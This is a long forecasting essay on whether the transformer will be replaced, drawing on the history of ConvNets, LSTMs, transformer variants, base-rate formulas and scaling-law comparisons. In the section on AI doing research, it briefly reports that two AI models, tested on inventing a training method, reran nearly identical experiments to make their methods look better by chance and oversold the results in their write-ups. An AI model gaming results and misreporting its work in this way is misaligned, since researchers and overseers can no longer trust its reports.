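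Fourteen million pictures is far fewer than 300 million, and defenders of ViT had always said that it outperforms ConvNets at scale. Smith and colleagues tested that claim in 2023. They pretrained an unchanged NFNet, a pure ConvNet published at about the same time as the first vision transformers, on about four billion labelled pictures. They compared it with published results for transformers that other Google researchers had pretrained on a three-billion-picture version of the same collection. Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' compute for the same type of chip.

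| Model | Type | Pretraining, TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | ConvNet | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

An extra augmentation step during fine-tuning raised the ConvNet to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues concluded that there was no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs are better than ConvNets in a fair comparison. Earlier studies had mostly compared ViTs with the original ResNet, and nobody had trained a ConvNet with as much compute as the largest ViTs. The comparison has weaknesses. NFNet was designed for TPU-v4 chips and runs less efficiently on others, the two groups used slightly different data, and ImageNet may no longer separate good models well at accuracies near 90%, since some of its labels are wrong.

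Newer results are still mixed. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a ConvNet and a transformer for three-dimensional medical scans, both pretrained to fill in hidden parts of a scan. Enlarging the transformer brought substantial gains, but enlarging the ConvNet brought no consistent benefit, so the developers released a small ConvNet and a large transformer. The two also had complementary strengths on local and global tasks. The difference in gains supports the older claim about scaling, at least for this pretraining method, but it could also arise if the method suits transformers better.

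*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) instead found that more pretraining narrowed the differences between architectures in how closely their internal activity matched recordings from the visual parts of the brain. With little pretraining, the differences were large, and a recurrent ConvNet called CORnet-S matched the recordings much better than ViTs did. With more pretraining, ViTs could overtake it. This is only indirect evidence, because similarity to a brain is not a measure of accuracy, but it fits the pattern Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw, in which built-in assumptions help most when data is scarce.

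Computer vision did move to transformers, but most of their accuracy advantage probably didn't come from attention, at least in image classification. Vision transformers have also kept their position for reasons other than accuracy. Smith and colleagues mention that the same components can handle several kinds of input, which is useful for models that combine images and text. A challenger to the transformer might likewise win adoption through convenience or a better recipe. But matching the transformer's performance may not be enough. ConvNeXt and NFNet both matched vision transformers, ConvNeXt only 15 months after ViT appeared, and neither displaced them.

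### Challengers to the LSTM

The LSTM controls its memory with gates, numbers between zero and one that set how much to write, keep and read at each step. Researchers had long suspected that some of this machinery was unnecessary. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, tested eight variants, each with one change to the standard design. The tasks were speech recognition, handwriting recognition and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. They tried each design on each task with 200 random settings of the learning rate, the network size and a few other quantities. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time, and no variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing the gate that lets it forget made it clearly worse on all three tasks. Two simplifications did no significant harm, so the standard design was more complex than it needed to be.

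Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, searched much more widely. Their program kept a list of the 100 best designs found so far, starting with only the LSTM and a simpler relative called the GRU. It repeatedly picked a design and altered it at random by swapping, inserting or removing an operation. Each new design first had to memorise and repeat five symbols. Those that passed were tested on arithmetic, imitation XML code and ordinary English text, and had to reach 90% of the GRU's performance on one task before moving to the next. The program tested about 10,000 designs, of which 1,000 passed the memory test, and tried 230,000 settings in all.

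The best design beat both the LSTM and the GRU on some tasks but not on all. Most of the GRU's advantage over the LSTM came from the LSTM's usual starting values, and adding 1 to the bias of the LSTM's forget gate closed the gap. With the usual values, the gate begins near 0.5, so it halves the stored information at every step and keeps only a thousandth of it after ten. The added bias raises the gate's starting value to about 0.73, which keeps roughly 4% after ten steps.

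Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found the same problem in published records. They compared the LSTM with the Recurrent Highway Network, which had set several records, and with a cell that an automated search at Google had chosen from thousands of candidates. They tuned the settings of each automatically, with about 1,500 trials in one reported case. The scores are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 58 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 58 equally likely words.

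| Design, with 24 to 28 million parameters | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The highway network led the LSTM by 3.6 points before the tuning and trailed it by 3.9 afterwards. Melis and colleagues regarded a difference of 1.0 as reliable, but they couldn't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs. On a third dataset, the two designs were almost equal and neither reached the existing record, though Melis and colleagues trained for far less time than the highway network's inventors had. Still, tuning mattered more than the choice among these three designs.

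Melis and colleagues published in July 2017, a month after the transformer appeared. Anyone who used the record of failed challengers to forecast the LSTM's future that summer would have been wrongly confident that it would remain dominant, because the record did not include the kind of design that won. In the search by Jozefowicz and colleagues, each candidate took only the previous state and the current input, so no sequence of mutations could have produced a layer with direct access to every earlier token. The ten thousand failed variations on the LSTM are therefore strong evidence about similar designs but provide very little evidence about others.

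### Challengers to the transformer

Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, compared transformer variants much as Greff and colleagues had compared LSTM variants. They rebuilt about 50 variants in one codebase and pretrained each on roughly 34 billion tokens of web text. The baseline had 223 million parameters. Most variants matched it in either parameter count or number of operations, and nearly all used the same settings.

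In their results table, 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, some by 0.01 or less. Most of the useful changes were either small, such as a different activation function in the feed-forward part (1.789 for the best), or added parameters or computation. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with about five times as many parameters and a similar number of operations, had the lowest loss at 1.758. Variants that removed attention's query-key comparison did badly. Two types of convolution ended at 1.989 and 2.047, and three versions of the Synthesizer layer, which produces attention patterns without comparing tokens, ended between 1.962 and 2.009.

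One objection is that a new design needs its own settings. Narang and colleagues tested this with the Universal Transformer, the looped model from 2018. Its loss early in training was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 further configurations, and the best reached 2.265, mainly by cutting the number of loops from 16 to two. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Several of the methods that did help came from the same codebase, which suggests that many published gains depend on details of the original implementation.

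Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They trained 19 modifications and an unmodified baseline at 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, and scored them on 12 benchmarks. To measure noise, they repeated the baseline run and found that scores differed by about 0.2 percentage points. After correcting for testing many methods at once, they found that two modifications were significantly better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five were significantly worse. One of the two better modifications then failed to train at three billion parameters, with three different random seeds.

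This is good evidence that most small improvements to transformers disappear in a controlled test, but weaker evidence about replacements for the transformer. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out linear attention and state space models, and used texts of only 1,024 tokens, which is too short for more efficient attention to help much. They also didn't tune each method separately. A proposal from the Kimi team had one of the worst results, a loss of six points, and it is hard to know how much of that loss better settings would recover.

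The proposals closest to a real replacement for the transformer try to keep attention's computation from growing with the square of the text's length. By mid-2023 researchers had published more than 80 papers on such methods. Some proposed carrying a compressed memory from one stretch of text to the next, and many others proposed forms of sparse or linear attention. Researchers had a strong motive, because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once. Yet the leading general-purpose language models with published designs were still ordinary dense transformers or close variants, and the alternatives had found only niche uses. Each had drawbacks, usually in accuracy, simplicity or speed on real chips.

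The transformer also became faster. FlashAttention, released in 2022, computes the same softmax attention but moves less data to and from the chip's slower memory. Full attention became practical at sequence lengths that had been the main reason to replace it, and alternatives had to beat a faster baseline.

The record contains challengers that have definitely lost and others that have not won yet, and it is often impossible to tell them apart at the time. A forecaster would have listed ConvNets as a failure in 2010 and linear attention as one in mid-2023. Three years later, linear attention made up about three quarters of the attention layers in Kimi K3, six years after Katharopoulos and colleagues described the basic form. Adoption was uneven, since MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention in a large model and then went back to full attention.

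### Choices that move the base rate

The number of past changes depends on what counts as a change. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and written-out reasoning in 2024. The last two changed how developers train the model and how the model uses its output, but not its architecture. A forecast of whether something will replace the transformer should therefore count neither.

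| What counts as a change | Changes in language models since 2012 |
|---|---|
| A new architecture replaces the incumbent throughout the field | Transformer |
| A large part of the incumbent is replaced, in most leading models | Transformer, mixture-of-experts |
| Half of the attention layers are replaced, in at least one very large model | Transformer, Kimi K3's hybrid |
| Any landmark on Alexander's list | Transformer, human feedback, written-out reasoning |

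The LSTM could be added to every row except the last. Greff and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it had recently become the leading method for many problems, two decades after its invention. It is not in the table of dates because it became dominant in speech, handwriting and translation at different times, and no single result was comparable to AlexNet's.

The starting year also affects the estimated rate of change. People choose 2012 because of AlexNet, so a record that starts there begins with a success. Vision then has two changes in 14 years, or one every seven. Starting with the first ConvNet papers in 1989 gives the same two changes in 37 years. For language, a record that starts in 2017 has one change in nine years if it includes the transformer's arrival and none if it starts just after.

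Selection affects the lags even more than the count. Three of the four lags in the table are 14 months or less, but the table contains only architectures that won, and people remember quick wins best. ConvNets took more than two decades to spread and the LSTM almost as long, so the transformer's 12-month lag doesn't rule out a design published in 2023.

A success rate per challenger depends almost entirely on how finely someone divides up the failures. Four successes would be an excellent record against Greff's eight variants but a very poor one against the 10,000 designs of Jozefowicz and colleagues, most of which were random edits of one another. Counting changes per year avoids this problem, but it does not account for the fact that far more people are looking for new architectures now than in 2012.

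Vision and language are not independent either. In three of the four changes, the same invention moved into a new field. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the vision transformer (ViT) as close as possible to the language transformer, partly so that they could use existing efficient code almost unchanged. Peebles and Xie then built the diffusion transformer on ViT, and Xie was also one of the inventors of ConvNeXt. Both the vision transformer and the diffusion transformer had tested software, suitable chips and a record of success elsewhere before their first papers came out, which helps explain their short lags.

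A challenger to the transformer in language would have none of this unless it had already won in another field. Its closest precedent is a single case, the change from LSTMs to transformers. Treating the four changes as independent would make the record look much more informative than it is.

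## Turning the record into a probability per year

There is only one close precedent, so any base rate rests on that event and the nine and a half years since then without another. A few short formulas can still give a starting number. The numbers below are for the transformer losing its lead throughout the field within four years, which means by the end of 2030 for a forecast made in December 2026. That condition is harder to meet than the ones in versions A, B and C, which each need only one competitive model.

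### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander recommends it as the default for anyone who knows nothing about how a process works. His example is a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. Under the rule, someone who knows only this should put the chance of an eruption in the coming year at about 1 in 100,000.

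The formula follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the transformer's reign. The fraction of the reign that is already over is then equally likely to be anything between zero and one. If the transformer has led for a years and will lead for more than t further years, that fraction is below a/(a + t), so:

P(leads for t more years) = a / (a + t)

Counting from June 2017, a is 9.5 years. The median wait is another 9.5 years, to mid-2036. The 25th percentile is a third of a, about 3.2 years, and the chance of a change within four years is 4/13.5, or 30%. In an essay on new paradigms for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander does the same calculation with round numbers and gets a median of nine years and a 25th percentile of three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are 16 and five years. Alexander argues that people who think artificial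 general intelligence needs a new paradigm should still expect one fairly soon.

Lindy's law implies that the yearly probability of a competitive alternative emerging falls with time, because each year without one is evidence that the transformer is durable. The probability is 9.5% for the coming year and 7.4% for the fourth year if no such alternative has emerged by then.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. In June 2017 the LSTM was about 20 years old, which gives a 17% chance of replacement within four years. Counting only the roughly three years it had led gives 57%. The formula also did badly in June 2018, when it gave the year-old transformer an 80% chance of losing its lead by 2022. People tend to ask the question when a challenger has just done well, as Kimi K3 did in July 2026, rather than at random moments, which is a reason to go somewhat above 30%.

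### A constant hazard rate

A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate for architecture changes is a constant λ. The chance of no change in t years is then e^(−λt). One architecture change in language modeling since 2012 suggests a λ of 1/14, which makes the chance of a change within four years 25%.

One event leaves λ very uncertain, however, so it is better to average over the possible rates. That requires a prior, meaning a weight for each possible rate before looking at the record. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the prior 1/λ from the requirement that the answer must not depend on whether people count in months or years. It gives every factor of ten the same weight. Rates between one change per thousand years and one per century together count as much as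 rates between one per century and one per decade. Updating this prior on n changes in T years gives:

P(no change in t years) = (T / (T + t))ⁿ

With one change in 14 years, the chance of no change in the next four is 14/18, so the chance of at least one is 22%. Even after the update, the middle 90% interval for the rate runs from one change in about 270 years to one in about five. If no changes have been observed, the formula gives an absurd 100% chance of no change, because the prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero until a change is observed.

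Laplace's rule of succession avoids that problem by adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record. After S successes in T trials, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). But the result depends on how long a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil use the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of a second quiet decade is 67% if a trial is a decade, but 52% if it is a year. Their time-invariant version keeps the imaginary success but doesn't divide time into trials, which raises the exponent in the formula above from n to n + 1. With one change in 14 years, the chance of another within four years rises from 22% to 40%.

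Sevilla and Erdil don't count an event that determined where the record starts. If the record begins with the transformer's publication, that publication isn't counted, so the exponent is one and T is 9.5, which is Lindy's law again.

The imaginary success has a large effect here because there is only one real one. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it makes the rule too aggressive where there is good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly criticizes the ordinary rule for giving an event that has never happened a 50% chance in the first period, and recommends taking a lower first-period chance from comparable cases. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains such a method for forecasting artificial general intelligence. Computer vision has had about one change every 18 years since 1989, so one in 20 is a reasonable first-year chance for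 the transformer. After nine years without a change, the chance within the next four is 12.5%, compared with 29% for a first-year chance of 50%. This approach suits version C best, since every leading language model in this record has generated text token by token.

The choice of reference class matters even more than the choice of formula.

| Reference class | Changes and years | Chance within four years, prior 1/λ | With the imaginary success |
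|---|---|---|---|
| Vision since 1989, incumbent replaced | 2 in 37 | 19% | 27% |
| Language since 2012, incumbent replaced | 1 in 14 | 22% | 40% |
| Language since the transformer's arrival | 0 in 9.5 | No answer | 30% |
| Language since 2012, a large part of the incumbent replaced in most leading models | 2 in 14 | 40% | 53% |
| Landmarks on Alexander's list since 2012 | 3 in 14 | 53% | 63% |

The last row is a poor guide because two of its three landmarks did not change the architecture. The row above it counts mixture-of-experts as a change, which fits version A better than version B because a hybrid, like mixture-of-experts, replaces only part of a transformer. For a full replacement, the relevant rows are the single-change ones, which range from 22% to 40%.

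### An invention, then a wait for adoption

These formulas treat a change as a single event, but somebody has to publish an architecture before a leading laboratory can use it. A two-stage model separates the two. Suppose that successful inventions arrive at a constant rate μ of one in 14 years, and that the wait for adoption averages m years, with a constant hazard of its own. The chance that both stages finish within t years is:

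H = 1 − (e^(−μt) − μm·e^(−t/m)) / (1 − μm)

If the successor is already in print, only the wait remains, and the chance of adoption within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m). A forecaster who gives that case a probability of q gets:

P = q(1 − e^(−t/m)) + (1 − q)H

| Average wait for adoption | Successor still to come | Successor already in print | Even odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19% | 98% | 59% |
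| 3 years | 12% | 74% | 43% |
| 6 years | 7% | 49% | 28% |

The transformer took a year to reach frontier scale, and basic linear attention took six years to reach Kimi K3. The forecast depends far more on whether the transformer's successor already exists than on how long it takes to reach that scale.

Combinations in the table that pair a short wait with high confidence in an old candidate are hard to believe. If the average wait were one year, an architecture from 2023 would have only a 5% chance of still being unused after three years. Someone who gave even odds in December 2023 that Mamba was the transformer's successor, and expected an average wait of three years, should now be down to 27%, or 38% if they expected an average wait of six years. These figures assume that hybrids with a few Mamba layers don't count as adoption.

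A lag between invention and adoption doesn't by itself make changes rarer. If the process has run steadily for a long time, adoptions of earlier inventions make up for the new inventions that will be adopted too late to count. At one invention every 14 years, the chance of an adoption within four years is 25% whatever the lag, the same as for a constant hazard rate. The two-stage model is therefore useful mainly to someone who has a view on the architectures that have been invented but not yet adopted.

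Alexander expects a short wait between the invention of the next paradigm and its use at scale. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, and the laboratories now have the computers. A paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly get enormous amounts of compute from any laboratory willing to bet on it. Five years overstates the original lag, since OpenAI was using transformers within a year. The point about existing computers still holds, but it is doubtful that a laboratory would bet on a new paradigm.

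### More researchers, harder discoveries, fewer buyers

Far more people work on AI now than in 2012, so the past rate may be too low for the next four years. In the constant-hazard formula, multiplying the rate by k has the same effect as multiplying the years ahead by k. For one change in 14 years, the four-year chance becomes 4k/(14 + 4k), which is 36% if the rate doubles and 12.5% if it halves.

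Alexander thinks the rate has gone up. Discoveries in a field get harder as the easy ones run out, but the number of researchers usually grows too. Alexander thinks these two effects roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. AI has gained researchers at an exceptional pace, so Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

The effect of growing research effort depends on how fast discoveries get harder. If effort doubled every four years and every new architecture took the same effort to find, the next four years would contain slightly more effort than the past 14 combined, and the chance of a change in those four years would be 52%. If the effort needed rose as fast as the supply, the chance would stay at 22%. The record of failed challengers doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth, since most of them were small variations on existing designs.

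The concentration of compute, by contrast, lowers the probability, because only a few laboratories can now pay for a frontier run. Suppose that each laboratory has a 5% chance per year of training a challenger in a very large run. With 50 independent laboratories, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 92%, but with five it is 23%. Real laboratories hire from one another and use similar chips, so their decisions are not fully independent, which lowers the chance further.

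Concentration should matter less once one laboratory has succeeded. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a case in which many developers can easily replicate a software innovation, so other laboratories catch up soon after the first. If there are few laboratories, the first adoption may therefore take longer, but the architecture may then spread quickly. Versions A, B and C depend only on the first adoption, so on balance, concentration probably makes them less likely in any given year.

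### AI doing the research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and the best evidence on how much they speed it up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

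The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that the case for acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the doubling unsurprising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much.

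If architecture changes sped up by the same factor, the 22% from the constant-hazard formula would become 36%, with a range of 24% to 45%. But a laboratory can improve its models faster through better data, more reinforcement learning or quicker engineering without changing the architecture, so the forecast should depend on whether AI can invent a method and carry it through.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this directly for Epoch AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved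 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and their write-ups oversold the results. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither fully matched it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments, so implementing ideas was a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

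This is one task, and the invention was a method for training a model after its main run, not an architecture. But other tests gave similar results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much better on tasks where a program could check the answer.

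Architecture research falls somewhere between these cases. An agent can measure a small model's loss within hours, so it can try many variations. Testing whether a design still works at frontier scale takes months and a lot of money, and AI assistance shortens that part much less.

AI is already good at writing fast code for existing chips, which challengers need. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made a piece of code used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task thought the method used a strategy similar to that of the best humans but executed it better. If expert-level code were easy to get, challengers would lose one of their handicaps, but the transformer would also get faster.

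If engineering takes half the time between changes and ideas take the other half, doubling the speed of engineering alone shortens that time by a quarter and raises the 22% to 28%. A figure between 28% and 36% seems reasonable for the models of December 2026. It could be too low by 2028, because models are improving quickly and those in the Epoch AI test are no longer the newest.

### Whether laboratories will take the risk

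Alexander argues for an early new paradigm but also makes a claim that would delay its adoption. Alexander holds that new paradigms have proved useful when scaling the old one stopped improving results. Language models still improve with scale, so the frontier laboratories don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling ever stops working, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes.

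Taken literally, this means that the hazard rate is close to zero while scaling works and very high just after it stops. The chance of a change by 2030 is then roughly the chance that scaling stalls in time multiplied by the chance that one of the shelved proposals works. If those chances are 25% and 50%, for example, the result is 12.5%, little more than half of what the constant-hazard formula gives.

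But laboratories do change architectures while scaling works, if the change makes scaling cheaper. Mixture-of-experts spread through the leading models in that period, and Moonshot AI used linear attention in most of Kimi K3's attention layers. An architecture that reaches the same loss with less compute lets a laboratory keep scaling. Alexander's claim is therefore weak against version A. It is stronger against version C, because changing how a model generates text would also disrupt training and serving methods that now work well.

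The claim also fits the richest laboratories better than the rest, because a developer that cannot win by spending more has a reason to take a risk on something different. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, have each raised about a billion dollars for start-ups that are not built around scaling up language models. That is enough for serious experiments, though probably not for a training run at a tenth of the largest known compute by 2030.

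The few months of confusion also look optimistic. On Alexander's own list of landmarks, 43 years separate multi-layer networks from modern deep learning. Limited computing power was the main obstacle for much of that time, and it would not be now. But a laboratory would still need a series of larger runs before it could trust a proposal that nobody has trained beyond a few billion parameters. A stall might also frighten the investors who pay for those runs.

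## Measuring a challenger against the transformer

A base rate treats every possible successor alike, but several candidates already exist, and researchers can measure how close each one is to competing with the transformer. The evidence that deserves the most weight comes from training the challenger and a transformer on the same data at several compute budgets, fitting a scaling law to each series, and comparing the two curves. The curves show whether the gap grows or shrinks with compute, while a comparison at one size shows only which model is better at that size. The trend matters because nobody tries out a new architecture at frontier scale first.

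### The compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

Let method 1 be the transformer and method 2 the challenger. The reducible loss, which is the part above the floor E, follows A₁·C^(−α₁) for the transformer and A₂·C^(−α₂) for the challenger. E should be the same for both because it depends on the text and not on the model. The compute-equivalent gain f is the number by which the challenger can divide a transformer's compute C and still reach the same loss:

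A₂ · (C/f)^(−α₂) = A₁ · C^(−α₁)

Dividing both sides by A₂, raising them to the power −1/α₂ and solving for f gives:

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. For example, if both exponents are 0.1 and the challenger's coefficient A is 5% lower, the gain is (1/0.95)¹⁰, or 1.67. If the challenger has the larger exponent, its gain grows with compute. If it has the smaller one, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, after which the challenger needs more compute than the transformer. The table compares three challengers that have the same gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP with a transformer whose exponent is 0.100.

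| Challenger's exponent | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.105 | 1.67 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.095 | 1.67 | 1.0 | 0.63 |

At 10²⁶ FLOP, the challenger with the larger exponent needs a quarter of the transformer's compute, while the one with the smaller exponent needs 1.6 times the transformer's compute. Their exponents differ from the transformer's by only 5%, so researchers have to measure exponents very precisely in small runs before extending the curves to the frontier. Because relative efficiency changes with compute, a claim such as "three times as efficient" is incomplete without a compute budget.

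### From LSTMs to transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this function for the transformer's replacement of the LSTM, the only such replacement that has succeeded in language models. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, with about 40 training tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each budget. They also trained a "retro" transformer without later changes to the activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule.

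| Model | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

With the values for the LSTM and the modern transformer, the formula gives a gain proportional to C^0.28, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. The rounded values in the table give slightly lower figures. The fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM would be ahead in smaller runs.

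Comparing the two only in tiny models would have shown a modest advantage or none. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a transformative method can look unremarkable at small scale, and that discovering its value takes a lot of compute. The transformer's successor may therefore already have been published and look mediocre.

The changes made to transformers after 2017 barely altered the exponent, raising it from 0.089 to 0.093, so the gain grows by only about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. At a total loss of 5.3, the four changes together saved a factor of 1.33 according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 according to individual training runs. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for each change separately would have predicted 3.55. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. A forecaster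 therefore shouldn't multiply the gains that different papers report for different improvements.

### Limits of the small runs

These models are very small. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used for the larger 2017 transformer and less than a billionth of that used for Grok 4. A total loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so at that threshold the models still predicted text very poorly. The figure of 77 is an extrapolation, and the figure of 29 may be one too. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, but the largest LSTM run seems to have used only about 10¹⁷.

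Small errors in a scaling curve's slope grow quickly when the curve is extrapolated to much larger amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the advances they considered, from LSTMs to mixture-of-experts, together gave a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but that excludes any error from the choice of training settings.

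Those settings can matter a lot. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout that Melis and colleagues had recommended in 2017, and 5.9 without it. Gundlach and colleagues left it out, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap further or change the slope. The LSTM may have done worse because training passed its error signal back over only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of a sequence. But sequences of 128 tokens probably make the LSTM look better than longer ones would, since transformers tend to benefit more from long contexts.

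### A disputed factor of 60

Gundlach and colleagues describe their estimate of 77 times as slightly larger than earlier ones, and write that Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of 60 times to the transition from LSTMs to transformers. But Ho and colleagues' median estimate is 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which excludes 60. The 60 probably comes from a gain of 61 times that they mention but attribute to Hernandez and Brown (2020), who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent model on English-to-French translation. That gain also includes three years of other improvements, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

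The gap between 7.2 and 77 partly reflects the methods. Ho and colleagues fitted one scaling law to more than 200 published results on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, rather than running matched experiments. The law assumes that using a transformer cuts the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. It also assumes the same exponents for transformers and other models, so the estimated gain could hardly vary with scale. It is 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. Versions of the law with changing exponents fitted the data about equally well. The non-transformer group also included state space models and other designs besides LSTMs.

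The controlled experiment is better evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar result for speech models. The size of the advantage in 2017 is much less certain. Another estimate they cite, of 20 to 50 times at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, is closer to their own estimate than to the median from Ho and colleagues. The transformer was probably worth well over ten times the compute by 2017, but the precise figure of 77 deserves little confidence.

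### Hybrids against attention

Current challengers have much smaller measured gains. For the *Kimi Linear* report, Zhang and colleagues trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, used 3 billion of them per token, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid had three linear layers for every full-attention layer. They also trained a hybrid with an older linear layer, Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with one decay rate per head, while Kimi Linear's layers have a separate decay rate for each entry of the key. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions, and RULER tests retrieval and related skills in long texts.

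| Model | MMLU-Pro, context of 4,000 tokens | RULER, context of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Kimi Linear | 51.0 | 84.3 |

The older hybrid roughly tied with full attention, so mixing the two kinds of layer was not enough to beat it. Most of the advantage seems to come from the better linear layer.

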